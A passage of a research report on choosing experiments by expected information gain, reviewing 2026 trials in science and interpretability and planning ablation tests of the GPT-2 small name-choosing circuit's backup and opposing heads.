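Exploration can also uncover explanations that nobody had listed, which a calculation of expected information gain can't do. The kind of open-ended search that Wentworth recommends revealed the attention heads that make the model less likely to predict the correct name.

Expected gain can also mislead when a researcher is deciding whether to build a tool. Training a new SAE doesn't by itself distinguish between explanations, so its immediate expected gain is zero, and a researcher who considers only the next step will always choose a weak test instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher has ten days and the available tests give 0.05 bits a day, for a total of 0.5 bits. Spending the first three days on a tool that allows tests that give 0.5 bits a day would raise the total to 3.5 bits.

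*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) shows in simulations that methods choosing the step with the highest immediate gain always preferred weak tests to building a tool that would allow better ones. The set-up guaranteed this result, because building had an expected gain of exactly zero and ties never went to building. The paper's own method instead estimates the total resources needed to reach the goal, and builds the tool when that route seems to need fewer. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't show how often real research is like this.

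Even people who defend exploration need a way to notice when a line of work is failing. In the debate, one side argued that a promising direction and some feedback from reality can be enough to justify a project. The other agreed that researchers don't need a detailed plan, but wanted either steady improvement on a useful task or a clear argument that the work will eventually be useful. The SAE scores provide some feedback, but improving them isn't the same as improving on a useful task.

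### Trials of information-based choice

In 2026, several groups tested whether AI systems learn faster when they choose experiments by expected information gain. The systems chose between experiments in biology, chemistry or machine learning, not interpretability, and the people running the trials already knew the answers.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, used published data on how drugs affect genes, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. Each of 1,536 test cases paired one hypothesis, such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in these cells", with 16 related experiments whose results were hidden. The system revealed one result at a time. To estimate an experiment's expected gain, it used one model to generate two hypothetical results,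 one supportive and one unsupportive, and another model, Ibis0, to predict how much each would change the probability of the hypothesis.

| How the system chose its first experiment | Information gained |
|---|---|
| Expected gain, with imagined results | 0.155 bits |
| Expected gain, with results drawn from the training data | 0.131 bits |
| Asking a language model to choose (best of four) | 0.062 bits |
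| At random | 0.023 bits |

Choosing experiments by expected gain took 30% to 40% fewer experiments than choosing at random to reach a given level of belief in the right answer. On this measure, the advantage over asking Claude Opus 5 to choose was much smaller than in the first-experiment figures. On the drug data, the best language model did as well as the calculation. Ibis0 did no better than the other language models when asked to choose directly, so its training helped only when the system calculated the expected gain.

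The number of bits is probably too high, because one version of Ibis0 scored every method, and Igoe and colleagues found that this version's estimates shift about 2.4 times as much as the evidence justifies. The information-based methods also used Ibis0 to choose experiments, which may have favoured them. Revealing a published result takes no money or time, whereas real experiments differ in both.

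### When chasing the best score is worse than chance

A trial in *MECHVAR* (Guo, 2026) is closer to interpretability, because it aims to find out why a trained classifier succeeds. Guo trained six kinds of classifier on small images of handwritten digits, with two artificial shortcuts added to the data. The kinds differed in how much they could rely on the digits and on each shortcut. A program could run up to four of seven experiments to identify a classifier's kind. The experiments scrambled the image or changed one of the shortcuts, but did not alter the classifier's internals.

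Guo's method chooses the experiment on whose result the explanations disagree most. If explanation $h$ has probability $p_h$ and predicts the result $m_h$, the score for an experiment is the variance of the predictions:

$$V = \sum_h p_h\,(m_h - \bar m)^2, \qquad \bar m = \sum_h p_h m_h$$

This is much quicker to calculate than expected gain, and when the predictions are close together relative to the noise, it ranks experiments in the same order. The programs started with 41% accuracy, and improved like this:

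| How the program chose experiments | Correct after one | Correct after two |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected information gain | 93% | 100% |
| Largest disagreement (Guo's method) | 89% | 100% |
| At random | 83% | 95% |
| Best test of the current favourite | 81% | 99% |
| Highest expected classifier accuracy | 62% | 91% |

The program in the last row used the same probabilities and predictions as the information-based ones, but it always picked the experiment in which it expected the classifier to score best. It found the right explanation more slowly than random choice did. This is a reason to be cautious about research loops that aim for high benchmark scores, although researchers who revise an SAE do more than pick the change with the highest expected score.

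Guo also ran simulations with five explanations, ten possible experiments and a budget of four. When the program's predictions were right, choosing by expected gain identified the true explanation every time, and random choice did so 96% of the time. Expected gain had its largest advantage when the predictions were moderately wrong, with 94% against 75%. When they were badly wrong, the figures fell to 65% and 50%. Random choice suffered too because the program used the same predictions to interpret the results, so bad predictions are a problem however the experiments are chosen. The true explanation was always among the five, and the program would have had no way to recover if it had been missing.

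### Adding explanations when none of them fit

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) addresses the problem that a list of candidate formulas may be incomplete. The agent starts with several candidates, weights them by how well they fit the data, and runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most. If even the best candidate predicts badly, the agent prompts a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for new ones.

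In the chemistry trial, the agent had to find a formula for the speed of a simulated reaction from seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. It began with three measurements and chose 22 more. On average, it predicted the speed under new conditions better than the main baseline, which combines a language model with an automated search for formulas, given the same number of measurements. For one reaction, the agent added candidate formulas after the sixth and fifteenth measurements because none on its list fitted, and one of the later additions sharply reduced the error.

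It failed on another reaction whose true formula contained a simple power of one concentration. After 15 measurements, it had settled on a formula that levels off at high concentrations, with an error of 0.115, above the passing limit of 0.05. The baseline found nearly the right power and passed with an error of 0.018. The average comparison also leaves out a third of the 171 planned runs, mostly because it includes only runs where the baseline could be scored at every stage.

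The main comparison doesn't show how much of the agent's advantage came from choosing experiments, because the agent also proposed and fitted formulas differently. A test on simulated neurons shows how much the fitting can matter. In one case, two versions of the agent used the same candidates and the same ten well-chosen recordings. The version that allowed for random behaviour inside the neuron had an error of 0.38, while the version that wrongly assumed there was none had an error of 7.41.

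Two further trials suggest that calculating expected gain helps when a system can predict results well but can fail otherwise. In the chemistry benchmark from *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), systems had five experiments to find which of 20 mechanisms drove a simulated reaction. An approximate calculation of expected gain, using simulations of all 20 mechanisms, was more accurate than any language model tested. Weaker language models could often tell which mechanisms were still plausible but had trouble predicting how their results would differ in a new experiment.

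The other trial used the game 20 Questions. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained language models with expected gain as part of the reward, and more than doubled a small model's success rate. But an existing method that calculates expected gain for each question during the game did worse than the plain model in one of four settings.

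### The nearest interpretability experiments

As of December 2026, no published interpretability study appears to have chosen its ablations by expected information gain. A few have planned combinations of interventions in advance or changed them as results came in.

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) changed several components at once and worked out their separate effects afterwards. In a small transformer with 32 combinations of layer and position, 12 combined measurements were enough to recover the 32 individual effects almost perfectly (correlation 0.989). This worked because four of the effects accounted for nearly all of the total. A method that didn't assume a few large effects needed 32 measurements, as many as testing each combination separately. The count of 12 also seems to leave out the extra measurements used to decide how many effects to keep. *Compressed Sensing for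 Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach to find attention heads that matter for a particular task, and also assumes that there are few of them and that their effects add up.

The savings can be larger for interactions. Erramilli planted four effects among 64 artificial components, including pairs that matter only together. Between 64 and 72 combined measurements were enough to find the interacting pairs and predict new results, while methods that assumed the effects add up failed even with 256. Naming the right four of the 2,080 possible single and pairwise effects takes about 39 bits, so each combined measurement provided more than half a bit on average. Testing all 2,016 pairs separately would provide about 0.02 bits per test. The bit figures are this report's calculations.

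Adapting an experiment as it runs doesn't always reduce the number of samples it needs. Asiaee tested whether a reduced image classifier agreed with the original when both had some of their activations swapped. With swaps chosen at random, 64 samples were enough to confirm at least 90% agreement. When the program focused on swaps that seemed more likely to cause disagreement, it needed 131. This focus was better for finding failures, but here there were few to find. The more efficient design depends on the question, even for the same network and intervention.

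### A plan for one question about one circuit

The name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small is a convenient test of the procedure. Suppose we want to know why removing its three main name movers hardly lowers the model's preference for the right name. The eight backup heads might take over, or the two heads that normally lower this preference might stop doing so once the name movers no longer raise it. Both might happen. If neither does, the name movers may never have contributed much.

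The next step is to write down what each explanation predicts. Here the measurement is how much damage removing the name movers does, first with everything else intact and then with another group already removed:

| Explanation | Nothing else removed | Backups already removed | Opposing heads already removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backups take over | Small | Large | Small |
| Opposing heads stop pushing | Small | Small | Large |
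| Both | Small | Large | Large |
| Neither | Small | Small | Small |
| **Expected gain** | **0 bits** | **1 bit** | **1 bit** |

Identifying the right one of four equally likely explanations takes 2 bits. The ordinary ablation in the first column provides none, however many prompts we use. The other two tests together provide both bits if they are error-free. Removing the backups and the opposing heads at the same time is a worse single test, because three of the four explanations predict large damage, so it gives only 0.81 bits. We also need to set the threshold for large damage in advance, and half a logit more than in the first column would be reasonable.

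Before using these tests on GPT-2 small, we should calibrate them on small models in which we have planted each of the four structures. Suppose each test shows large damage in 90 of 100 models where it should and in 10 of 100 where it shouldn't. The expected information from each test then falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, so the two together give 1.06 of the 2 bits needed to identify the structure. Ten models of each kind would be too few, since 9 correct results out of 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. The planted models may also be easier to analyse than GPT-2 small, so the tests will probably make more errors on GPT-2 small.

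The two tests require six runs over the prompts: one with nothing removed, three that each remove one group, and two that each remove the name movers and one other group. Running all eight combinations takes only two more, so we may as well run them all. The calculation saves more runs when there are 144 separate heads to choose from. Here it mainly shows that we can't answer the question with the most obvious ablation. We should also run the same combinations with random heads in place of the backups and opposing heads, in case removing almost any group makes the name movers look more important.

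Erramilli has already measured these groups, using 128 pairs of names in eight types of sentence, so we can see how the plan would have turned out. The figures are the damage from removing the name movers, in logits, which we calculated from the published effects:

| Ablation method | Nothing else removed | Backups already removed | Opposing heads already removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | 0.30 | 1.38 | 2.13 |
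| Zero ablation | −0.12 | 1.15 | 1.57 |

With zero ablation, removing the name movers alone slightly helps the right answer, a result that could easily mislead on its own. But the damage grows by more than half a logit in both of the other columns, whichever method we use, so the results favour "both". In a separate test on 239 combinations of heads, a model that added up the groups' effects explained 75% of the variation. Adding an interaction between the name movers and the opposing heads raised this to 89%, while adding one between the name movers and the backups instead raised it only to 77%. The opposing heads therefore seem at least as important as the better-known backups for predicting an ablation's effect.

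If we had given each of the four explanations a probability of 20% and kept 20% for "none of these", "both" would now be at 65% under the assumed error rates. "None of these" would still be at 20%, on the same assumption as in the earlier example with eight explanations, so the next experiment should test a prediction of "both" that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if the backups and the opposing heads respond only to the loss of the name movers, they shouldn't affect each other, but they do, by about half a logit with either ablation method. The opposing heads may push against any name that other heads have copied, including names copied by the backups, and we should add that explanation to the list for the next round.
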